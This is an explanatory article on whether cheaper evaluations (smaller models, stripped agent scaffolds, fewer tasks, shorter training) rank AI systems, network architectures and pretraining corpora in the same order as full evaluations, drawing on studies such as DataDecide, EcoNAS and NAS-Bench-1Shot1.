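# Whether reduced-scale or scaffold-stripped AI evaluations rank systems correctly

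## What a reduced evaluation is and how its ranking is checked

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results. Evaluators mostly use the scores to make comparisons, such as which model to release, which training data to buy, or which agent belongs at the top of a leaderboard. Testing the full systems is often too expensive, so evaluators run a cheaper test, called a reduced evaluation or proxy, and assume that it will produce the same ranking. A reduced evaluation uses a smaller model, fewer components, fewer tasks or tighter resource limits. Researchers have checked whether the ranking carries over in particular cases by running both the full and reduced tests and comparing the results.

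### Models, scaffolds and full systems

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to open a file but cannot open the file itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions, carries out the model's requests, manages what the model sees at each step and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model solve such tasks. Many people call the same thing a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but notes that usage varies and that some products use "harness"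 for everything except the model. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers both parts.

A model in a scaffold is an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can have a very large effect on the agent's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2, an open coding model from Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the issues in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a scaffold with more features. It therefore makes little sense to ask how good Devstral-2 is at fixing software without specifying the scaffold. The full system, whose ranking the evaluator wants to know, consists of the model, scaffold, tools and resources.

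Evaluators can save money on any part of that package. They can shrink the model. In *DataDecide*, for example, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to find out which training data would be best for models with one billion. Evaluators can also strip the scaffold by removing an agent's planning step or tools, or by running every model in the same bare loop. Or they can leave the system unchanged and reduce the test, by using 50 tasks instead of 500, allowing one attempt instead of five, or setting tighter limits on time and text.

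The savings matter because agents are expensive to test. An agent may call its model dozens of times on one task, and each call costs money. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on one leaderboard of nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) notes that this covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark and only one run of each combination. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $163 to run one agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and a cost of $2,829 for the most expensive run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The scaffold accounts for much of the variation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks differed by a factor of 33.

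### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Suppose an evaluator has gone to the expense of running both tests on four systems. The numbers are invented.

| System | Full score | Full rank | Reduced score | Reduced rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 38 | 3 |
| B | 56 | 2 | 43 | 1 |
| C | 48 | 3 | 40 | 2 |
| D | 35 | 4 | 22 | 4 |

The score error is the difference between a system's reduced score and its full score. It is 22 points for A, 13 for B, 8 for C and 13 for D. An evaluator cannot tell from any one of these errors whether the order is right.

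Kendall's tau measures how closely two tests agree on the order of systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs. If the tests disagree on the order of A and B and of A and C but agree on the other four pairs, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for an identical one. When there are no ties, (tau + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the correct order, which is two thirds in this example.

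Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. System A moved two places, B and C one each, and D none, so S is 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Because rho squares the changes, one long fall lowers it more than several short ones. If the reduced order had been B, A, D, C, two pairs would still be wrong and tau would still be 0.33, but rho would be 0.6. Ndzomga warns that rho tends to be higher than tau for the same underlying agreement. A rho of 0.9 does not mean that nine pairs in ten are correct.

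Magnusson and colleagues use a more direct measure called decision accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs for which the small-scale test gives the same winner as the target scale. The target scale is the model size or training budget at which the decision will apply. Decision accuracy for the four systems above is again two thirds, while random guessing would score one half. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 training datasets using 150-million-parameter models, about 80% of pairs had the same winner as at one billion parameters, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.6.

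All three measures average over the whole list, so they can mislead someone who only wants the best system. Swapping the top two entries lowers tau by the same amount as swapping the bottom two. In the example, an evaluator who trusted the reduced test would deploy B and lose four points of full performance. If only C and D had changed places, the evaluator would have lost nothing. It is therefore worth checking separately whether the reduced and full tests rank the same system first.

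### When the order reverses

A ranking reversal is a pair of systems whose order in the reduced evaluation is the opposite of their order in the full one. The condition for it takes two lines of algebra. Let A beat B by g points in the full test. Let the reduction lower A's score by d_A and B's by d_B, where a negative value means that the score went up. Then

A's lead in the reduced test = g − (d_A − d_B).

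The order reverses exactly when system A's loss exceeds system B's by more than the original gap, or d_A − d_B > g. Any loss the two systems share cancels out and can't change the order.

The size of the score errors therefore doesn't determine whether the ranking is correct. Suppose systems A and B have full scores of 60 and 56, so that g is 4. One reduction lowers the scores to 40 and 36. These are very poor estimates of what the systems can do, but the order is right because both systems lost 20 points. Another reduction gives 57 and 58. These scores are off by only 3 and 2 points, but A lost 3 while B gained 2. That changes the difference between them by 5 points, more than the gap of 4, so the evaluator picks the wrong system.

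If the reduced test changes no score by more than e points, the changes in two systems' scores can differ by at most 2e, so any pair more than 2e apart in the full test keeps its order. With errors of up to 3 points, this guarantee covers only pairs more than 6 points apart, and the pairs people argue about tend to be closer than that.

A reduced evaluation can also predict scores poorly and still rank systems well. Ndzomga found this when predicting agents' full benchmark results from a subset of the tasks. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, the predictions for agents in an unfamiliar scaffold were worse than assigning every agent the average score, yet rho stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga explains that stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order. That is correct, but it only preserves the ranking when the distortion is roughly the same for every system.

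Removing a scaffold may change how models rank, because a scaffold can help some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. If a planning tool added ten points to every model's score, removing it would leave the ranking unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues found an interaction on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. An evaluator who used either scaffold for every model would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

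The reversal condition does not include how much the evaluator removed, so a ranking need not get steadily worse as more is removed. Removing two components can rank A and B more accurately than removing one, if the second removal lowers B's score by as much as the first lowered A's. The choice of what to cut matters even when the amount is fixed. Ndzomga compared task subsets of equal size and found that the easiest tasks reproduced the full ranking with an average rho of 0.894, against 0.638 for the hardest. A task that nearly every agent fails provides little information for ranking them.

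An evaluator needs to know whether a given reduction lowers some systems' scores more than others', and by more than the gaps between them. In practice, it matters just as much whether the evaluator could predict this without running the full test.

### Sampling noise and true reversal

The discussion so far has treated scores as exact, but they vary when a test is repeated, so two systems can swap ranks by chance. A true reversal is one that would remain if both tests were repeated indefinitely and the results averaged.

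Luck affects coding agents' scores considerably. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes the model deterministic, because small numerical differences in the serving software still lead to different words. One different word early on can change an agent's later actions. In a pair of runs on the same bug, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

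The standard deviation from run to run was typically about 1.5 points. If that noise is normally distributed, comparing two systems on a single run each gives the wrong winner about 3% of the time when the true lead is 4 points, 17% when it is 2 points, and nearly a third of the time when it is 1 point. Checking a reduced test against the full one is more error-prone, because either comparison can be wrong. If one system truly leads another by 2 points on both tests, and each system is run once on each test, the tests will still disagree about the winner roughly 29% of the time.

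The remedy is to run each system repeatedly, and systems with close scores need many runs. For a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula gives about 15.7 × (σ/g)² runs per system, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs and g is the gap between the two systems' scores, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a gap of 5 points needs 2 runs, a gap of 2 needs 9, and a gap of 1 needs 36.

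Their own data contain a reversal that passes this sort of check. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. At temperature zero in the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 20.4% and Qwen3-32B 16.4%, and DeepSWE-preview's worst run beat Qwen3-32B's best. In R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B led with 22.3% to DeepSWE-preview's 19.2%. Over ten runs, a gap of 3 points is well beyond what chance would produce. But the individual runs overlapped, ranging from 19.8% to 25.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 17.0% to 21.6% for DeepSWE-preview, so someone who ran each model once could easily have missed the reversal. The reversal also depends on the temperature setting. At the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview led in R2E-Gym by more than ten points.

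Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will score differently. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between such training runs at one billion parameters, so they defined the true winner of each pair by the average of three runs. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes the common leaderboard practice as ranking models by a single average score each, without indicating which leads the data support. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that neighbouring ranks on public agent leaderboards often do not support the claim that one system is better than the other.

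Repeating evaluations is expensive, and people reduce evaluations to save money. Running everything nine times would raise the cost of a $40,000 leaderboard to $360,000. For the same money, repeating a reduced test can sometimes identify the better system more reliably than running the full test once. For example, a reduced test might cost a tenth as much as the full test, have the same noise, and shrink a true 2-point lead to 1.5 points. Ten runs of it would cost the same as one full run and pick the wrong system about 1% of the time, compared with 17% for the full run. But if the reduced test favors the wrong system on average, extra runs make things worse because they increase the evaluator's confidence in that system.

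## Shrunken networks in the search for neural architectures

Neural architecture search was one of the first fields in which researchers measured whether reduced systems rank in the same order as full ones. An architecture is the design of a neural network, meaning which operations its layers perform and how the layers connect. Researchers write a program that tries thousands of designs instead of working one out by hand. Training them all at full size would take too much compute, so the program trains smaller versions, or stops training early, and picks the designs whose reduced versions do best. Around 2020, several groups trained both reduced and full versions of the same designs and compared the rankings. Some of the smallest reduced versions ranked the designs more accurately than larger reduced versions did.

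### The search loop and its shortcuts

A search program repeatedly proposes a design, trains a network of that design on labelled examples, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training to decide what to propose next. *A Survey on Computationally Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zhang and Jin, 2022) describes two common versions. In an evolutionary search, the program keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of the accurate ones and drops the less accurate ones. In a reinforcement-learning search, a second network generates the designs and receives a higher reward for more accurate ones. Training the candidates is the most compute-intensive step in both. One early search occupied 800 graphics processors for 28 days.

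Researchers reduce this computation in four main ways. They narrow the network by giving each layer fewer channels (the feature maps a layer computes in parallel), shrink the images, train for fewer epochs (passes through the training data), or train on a sample of the data. After the search, they build the winning design at full size and train it fully.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used several of these savings at once. They searched for a small building block, or cell, that they could stack to make a network of any size. They tried 20,000 cells on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained each candidate for only 20 epochs, in a network that repeated the cell fewer times than the finished networks would. They then trained the top 250 until they stopped improving, and chose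 the best.

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the eventual winner had ranked only 70th of those 250 in the reduced-scale test. The survey credits this figure to Zoph and colleagues, but their paper describes the retraining without giving the winner's earlier rank, so the figure rests on the survey. If it is right, the reduced-scale test was very good at narrowing down the candidates, because 70th out of 20,000 is within the top half of one percent. But it was a poor guide to which of the leaders was best. If Zoph and colleagues had retrained only the top 50, they would have missed the eventual winner. Leading designs tend to have similar accuracies, so small differences in how much accuracy each loses at reduced scale are enough to reorder them.

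CIFAR-10 was itself a stand-in for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Zoph and colleagues report results on both for the best cells from three searches, named A, B and C. In small networks, A did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, A had an error of 3.41%, C 3.59% and B 3.73%. On ImageNet, A had an accuracy of 74.0%, B 72.8% and C 72.5%. B and C swapped places, but this may mean little because the gaps between them are small and the networks differ somewhat in size.

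### Measuring each reduction separately

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe *EcoNAS* as the first systematic study of how these reductions affect rankings. They trained 50 randomly generated designs in full on CIFAR-10, for 600 epochs. They then trained the same designs under 200 reduced settings, each a different combination of the four reductions, and calculated Spearman's rho between the ranking under each setting and the ranking from full training.

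| What they reduced | Full value | Reduced values | Effect of reducing it on rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the first cell | 36 | 24, 18, 12, 8 | Usually raised it |
| Image width in pixels | 32 | 24, 16, 12, 8 | Usually lowered it, but unevenly |
| Training epochs | 600 | 120, 90, 60, 30 | Lowered it, most sharply from 60 to 30 |
| Share of training images | All | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Lowered it |

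For a fixed number of training steps, using all the images gave better rankings than using half of them for twice as many epochs.

Shorter training reversed the order of two of the networks. After 600 epochs, network A reached 95.27% accuracy and network B 94.58%, so A led by 0.69 points. After 30 epochs, A had 82.42% and B had 86.21%, so B led by 3.79 points. A short test favors designs that learn quickly, and B learned faster than A even though its final accuracy was lower.

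More surprisingly, Zhou and colleagues found that at most image sizes, networks with fewer channels were a better guide to the full network than wider ones. The setting they adopted for their own search used 8 channels, images 8 pixels wide, all the training data and 60 epochs, and its rho was 0.85. By their rule of thumb, the narrower network and smaller images cut the computation in each epoch by a factor of about 256. Zoph and colleagues' setting kept all 36 channels and full-size images, and its rho was 0.65. The setting from AmoebaNet, a well-known evolutionary search, used 24 channels and full-size images, and its rho was 0.70.

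These comparisons don't isolate the effect of width. The two older settings trained for only 20 and 25 epochs and stacked fewer cells, and Zhou and colleagues found that both reductions make the ranking less accurate. With 8 channels and 8-pixel images, lengthening training alone from 35 to 60 epochs raised rho from 0.74 to 0.85. The adopted setting also uses the smallest images, although shrinking images was the less dependable way to reduce compute. Zhou and colleagues chose it because it combined high speed with good agreement. Settings that differ only in channels provide better evidence about width, and among them rho usually rose as the network narrowed.

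Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because overfitting disturbs the ranking. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones, and the usual sign is a gap between its accuracy on training images and on test images. They based their hypothesis on finding a smaller gap in narrower networks and on plotting the gap against rho across the reduced settings. They didn't vary the amount of overfitting while keeping the width fixed, for example with a technique that discourages it, so narrow networks may rank better for some other reason. Overfitting is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because longer training improved the rankings even though it usually makes overfitting worse.

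The figure of 0.85 may not hold up elsewhere. With 50 networks, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91. Zhou and colleagues also picked this setting from 200 they had tried on the same 50 networks, and the best of 200 imprecise estimates is probably somewhat too high. However, when they allowed for noise in the accuracies by treating differences of up to 0.15 points as ties, the results barely changed, and some settings gave consistent results on 100 networks.

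*FEAR* (Dey, Shah and Bubeck, 2021) reports that the EcoNAS setting ranked designs less well when Abdelfattah and colleagues tried it on a larger set, all 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201, a public table of fully trained networks. Abdelfattah and colleagues found a different setting that worked better on that table, but warned that such settings don't carry over to other families of designs, even when the images and the task are the same.

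### When a larger stand-in ranks worse

Zela, Siems and Hutter (2020), in *NAS-BENCH-1SHOT1*, varied width and depth together. They sampled 150 designs and trained each in smaller networks with three, six or nine cells and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 36 channels. They then compared the designs' ranking in these networks with their ranking in NAS-Bench-101, an earlier table that covers about 423,000 designs, each trained from scratch three times. The full networks in that table have nine cells and start with 128 channels.

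With nine cells, rho increased with the number of channels up to 16, then fell at 36. The 36-channel network was the closest to the full one in depth and width and took more compute to train than the 16-channel network, but it ranked designs less accurately. With three cells, two channels gave the strongest agreement over the course of training, while wider networks were worse early on and no better at the end.

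An evaluator therefore can't assume that a stand-in will rank better because it uses more compute or more closely resembles the full system. The decline at nine cells rests on a single comparison, between 16 and 36 channels, because Zela and colleagues tested no width between those two and none above 36. But it fits what Zhou and colleagues found in different networks. The two studies differ on the best width. In most of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, narrower was better down to 8 channels, whereas in Zela and colleagues' nine-cell networks 16 channels beat 8, so a rule of using as few channels as possible would not have carried over from the first study to the second. Zela and colleagues conclude that there are good combinations of width and depth, and leave finding them to future work.

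Zela and colleagues also measured a more drastic shortcut called weight sharing. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate. To score a candidate, it switches off the rest of the network and uses the weights already learned, instead of training the candidate separately. This takes very little compute, but the resulting ranking was almost useless. For four of the five search methods tested, the rank correlation (rho) with the true ranking lay between −0.25 and 0.3, in a comparison that covered as many as 137,406 designs. The fifth method, ENAS, showed some agreement with the true ranking in one family of designs but ranked designs in the other two families somewhat backwards. ENAS and a random search with shared weights both choose their final design by these scores, and both mostly found poor ones.

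### Promoting the leaders of a cheap round

Using a low-compute test only to eliminate weak candidates can protect a search against the test's errors. The basic procedure, successive halving, trains every candidate briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. Suppose it trains 16 candidates to epoch 25, the best 8 to epoch 50, and the best 4 to epoch 100. If each survivor continues from where it stopped, the total is 800 epochs, half the 1,600 needed to train all 16 to the end. Hyperband, an extension, runs the procedure several times with different starting budgets, in case one first round is too short. BOHB adds a statistical model that uses earlier results to choose which candidates to try next.

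Zhou and colleagues built this idea into their own search. In each cycle, the program created 16 new designs and trained them for 20 epochs. It then trained the 8 best networks that had reached 20 epochs for another 20, and the 4 best that had reached 40 epochs for another 20. Zhou and colleagues compared this staged search, which averaged 35 epochs per new design, with one that gave every design 35 epochs. Each search trained about 1,000 designs for about 35,000 epochs in total. The staged search found a network with 2.62% error, against 2.94% for the uniform one. Because the staged search ranked its leaders more reliably, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the top 5 in full, whereas Zoph and colleagues had retrained 250.

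Successive halving loses the best candidate if it falls below the cut in any round, because later rounds test only the survivors. Keeping a weak candidate does much less harm. It uses some computation, but a longer round can still remove it. So the early rounds don't need to rank the candidates correctly, as long as the best one stays above the cut. In the reported case, a cut at 250 kept the winner, which ranked 70th, but a cut at 50 would have removed it. The cut has to keep more candidates when the early test is noisy or when good designs improve slowly at first.

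How often good designs start slowly depends on the designs. Dey and colleagues measured how long 1,000 of the networks in NAS-Bench-201 took to reach a modest level of accuracy on three image datasets. They found no "late-bloomers", meaning slow starters that finished among the best, so dropping the slowest starters would have been safe in that collection. Some weak networks also reached the threshold quickly, so speed alone wasn't enough to pick the best network. A tighter cut is riskier. A search that trained only networks A and B from Zhou and colleagues, and kept the one that was ahead after 30 epochs, would have discarded the better one.

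Staged methods also assume that each round, which uses more compute than the one before it, ranks candidates better. This is usually true when the rounds differ in the number of epochs, but it can fail when they differ in something else, as it did when Zela and colleagues went from 16 channels to 36. A program that used those two widths as successive rounds would spend more compute to get a worse ranking, and could eliminate a winner that the 16-channel round had kept.

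### Choosing which reduction to use

Ye, Li and Chen (2026), in *Less Is More*, examined this assumption outside neural networks, in tuning the settings of databases, web servers and compilers, where measuring one configuration can take minutes. They measured 1,000 configurations of PostgreSQL, a database, under a full test that took about 250 seconds per configuration and under ten faster versions of it. Some of the slower versions among those ten agreed with the full test's ranking less well than faster ones did.

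Another of their PostgreSQL tests shows why. The full test ran for 180 seconds on tables of 5 million rows. When Ye and colleagues shortened the run to 30 seconds but kept the table size, the search found configurations almost as good as those from the full test, and finished about 36 hours sooner. When they ran it for 60 seconds on tables of about 1 million rows, the search found configurations that did badly in the full test. A database's performance can depend heavily on how much data it holds, so the smaller tables probably changed which configurations were best, while the shorter run mostly preserved their ranking.

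Ye and colleagues consider the usual assumption reasonable for tuning how a neural network is trained, where reduced tests typically use fewer epochs. For other software, they recommend choosing the reduced test by measurement. Their program, MFTune, spends a quarter of its budget comparing reduced tests and picks the one with the highest rho relative to the resources it uses. It then spends half the budget searching mainly with that test and the last quarter improving the best settings it found, using the full test. MFTune ranked first or joint first on five of six pieces of software in a comparison with ten other tuning programs.

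Four of the ten methods were staged, including Hyperband and BOHB. On PostgreSQL, all four did worse than a plain evolutionary search that used only the full test. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that using more resources for a test always gives a better ranking. On MySQL, another database, however, all four beat the same evolutionary search.

### How many systems a check needs

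Someone who measures rho before choosing a reduced test has to decide how many systems to run through both the reduced and the full test. Suppose they try 15 architectures and get a rho of 0.72. If the two rankings were unrelated, a result that strong would occur less than 1% of the time, so the reduced test almost certainly contains some information about the full ranking. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the test could be barely useful or better than the one Zhou and colleagues adopted.

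The evaluator would learn even less about the best designs from the check. If the evaluator chose the 15 at random from a large collection, there is an 86% chance that none of them came from the top 1%. Rho averages over the whole list, so Dey and colleagues reported it separately for the top 10% of designs, the top 20% and so on.

MFTune estimates rho from ten configurations because each one takes so long to measure. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that using more might be more reliable but would take longer. To see how much choosing the reduced test by measurement helped, they also ran a version that picked it at random. The measurement-based version did better on most of the software, but on PostgreSQL it reached 571 transactions per second, while the random version reached 601.

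A complete table of results eliminates sampling error. *ZAPS* (2026) gives the rho of 13 scores that take very little compute, across all 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201. Some are as simple as a count of the network's parameters, and none requires training the candidate. On CIFAR-10, their rhos range from −0.27 to 0.78. An evaluator who tried all 13 on a sample of 15 designs could easily pick the wrong one, because the highest rho in so small a sample may be due to chance. Even the complete table shows only how well the scores work on the designs in it. Dey and colleagues report that several scores of this kind did well on NAS-Bench-201 but poorly on NAS-Bench-101.

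## Small pretraining runs used to choose training data

Before training a large language model, a developer must choose its training text. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens. The developer usually has several candidate collections of text, or corpora. One might be a broad crawl of the web, another the same crawl with the low-quality pages filtered out, and a third a mixture that includes code and scientific papers. The budget covers only one large run, so the developer trains a small model on each corpus, tests the small models, and trains the large model on the corpus whose small model scored best.

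Small pretraining runs compare the same corpora as full-size runs and shrink only the model, although the model also sees less of each corpus. In architecture search, by contrast, shrinking a network alters the design being tested. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues checked the small models' ranking of corpora by also training full-size models on every corpus, though these had a modest one billion parameters. Training all the models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

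### The DataDecide experiment

The 25 corpora come from public sources such as Dolma, C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM. Many are variants of one another. Magnusson and colleagues removed the code or the Reddit posts from Dolma, kept only the top few percent of documents under various quality filters, and mixed Dolma with DCLM in three proportions. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus, with three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models.

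Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the 150-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Because the number of tokens shrinks with the model, a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the compute. By this formula, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a run at the target scale, and a 4-million-parameter run about 0.001%. Training a 150-million-parameter model on each of the 25 corpora takes about half the compute of one target run.

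Magnusson and colleagues tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong answer, after an adjustment for length. They ranked the corpora by the average score of the one-billion-parameter models and treated that ranking as the true one. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy was about 80% at 150 million parameters, so the small models picked the wrong corpus in about 60 pairs.

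In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. A larger model stopped partway through training ranked the corpora about as well as a smaller model fully trained with the same compute. In the architecture studies, by contrast, shortening training and narrowing the network had opposite effects on the ranking.

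Results differed widely across the ten benchmarks in the average. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the small models ranked the corpora consistently well with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the ranking was hardly better than guessing until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained versions of the one-billion-parameter models themselves. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the ranking was uninformative up to a certain amount of compute and then improved steadily. A developer who cares about one ability therefore can't rely on the overall figure of 80%.

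Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would work. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of its training run, also divided by the average. In the DataDecide models, neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it, accounting for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. A developer can calculate this ratio from the small models alone, before paying for a large run.

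### Extrapolating a curve instead of ranking at one size

Ranking corpora at a single small model size ignores how quickly the models trained on each corpus improve with size. Models trained on corpus A might be better at 150 million parameters, while those trained on corpus B improve faster and overtake them before one billion. A developer can try to anticipate this by training models of several sizes on each corpus, fitting a curve to each set of results, and ranking the corpora by the performance the curves predict at the target size.

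Magnusson and colleagues fitted the curve in two steps. They first predicted the model's loss on the benchmark answers, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct text, from the compute C:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here E is a floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and A and α determine how far above the floor the loss starts and how fast it falls. An S-shaped curve then converts the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. This curve is flat near chance, then rises and levels off at the top. Both curves were fitted separately for each corpus.

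None of the eight versions of curve fitting tested gave better decisions than ranking at a single model size with the same compute. Even when the standard version used every size below one billion parameters, its predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Single-size ranking probably held up partly because models of one size all fall short of the target in much the same way, whereas each corpus has its own fitted curve with its own error. It probably also helped that the compute needed to train several sizes on each corpus could instead be used to train one larger size.

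Magnusson and colleagues often saw one corpus's curve cross another's as model size increased, although they found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. Ranking corpora at a single size gets every real crossing above that size wrong, so a better extrapolation method could still beat it. The team tested eight fairly simple methods and offers DataDecide for testing others.

### Small models that score at chance

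On a hard benchmark, a small model may do no better than guessing. If two corpora produce small models whose true accuracies on a four-option test are 25.0% and 25.5%, the model trained on the worse corpus will score higher roughly 40% of the time on a test of 1,000 questions, because chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The problem is worse for mathematics and programming, where the model must write out an answer and a small model gets almost none right. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on a single corpus and found that its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was very noisy and tended to fall, while larger models steadily improved.

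Accuracy discards most of the information in the model's output. Suppose a small model trained on corpus X gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and its most likely wrong answer 0.05, while a model trained on corpus Y gives them 0.04 and 0.05. Both models get the question wrong and score zero, even though the second gives the correct answer twice the probability. Over hundreds of questions, such differences can show which corpus is better for learning the subject.

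Magnusson and colleagues compared several scores of this kind. Correct probability is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. Total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answer options. Margin is the correct answer's probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and normalised correct probability is the correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the options. They used these scores only for the small models and ranked the one-billion-parameter models by accuracy.

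For most small sizes, correct probability and total probability predicted the target ranking at least as well as any other score, and on five of the ten benchmarks they were clearly better. Total probability includes the probability a model gives to wrong options. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that these options usually belong to the same subject as the right one, so a high total may mean that the corpus covered that subject. With correct probability, decision accuracy was above 80% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks at 0.01% of the target compute, roughly what a 10-million-parameter model needs.

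With test models that used more than about a tenth of the target compute, however, accuracy tended to predict the ranking better than correct probability did, and the decision accuracy of correct probability sometimes fell as the models grew. A developer who can train test models that large should therefore use accuracy.

Heineman and colleagues tested a similar score, bits per byte, on 30 benchmarks. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. The table gives their decision accuracy in using DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of the one-billion-parameter models.

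| Benchmark | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
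| Average score over all 30 | Mixed | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Heineman and colleagues compute decision accuracy with the same score at both sizes, so their 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at one billion. It doesn't mean that the chosen corpus produces a model that solves more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, their results stayed close to chance, even when they scored the small models by correct probability. Decision accuracy rose above 80% when they ranked the one-billion-parameter models by correct probability too.

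One-billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy is probably mostly noise, which no small-scale test can predict. If so, the probability-based ranking may well be the better guide to which corpus is best for learning mathematics. But confirming this would require larger models that can solve the problems, and DataDecide has none. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether replacing accuracy with probability as the target is justified.

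### Scoring a worked solution

Koh and colleagues wanted to predict reasoning ability. They argue that the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's official answer is often a poor measure of it. A small pretrained model has been trained mostly on long stretches of ordinary prose. The official answer may be a bare number or a terse derivation in an unusual format, and the model assigns such text a low probability whether or not it has learned anything relevant.

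The rBridge method replaces the official answer with a solution written out in full by a much stronger model. The small model reads this solution one token at a time rather than solving the problem itself, and the test records the probability the model assigned to each token before seeing it. On five benchmarks, a one-billion-parameter model's average loss was 74.7% lower on these solutions than on the official answers, which suggests that the solutions are much closer to its training text.

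rBridge also gives some tokens more weight than others. For each token, it multiplies the small model's loss by the probability that the stronger model gave to that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The purpose is to emphasise the steps that matter to the solution and play down line breaks, numbering and incidental choices of phrasing. The weighting contributed little in most of their tests. In predicting the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model, the unweighted solutions already explained 86.7% of the variation on average, and the weights raised this to 87.4%.

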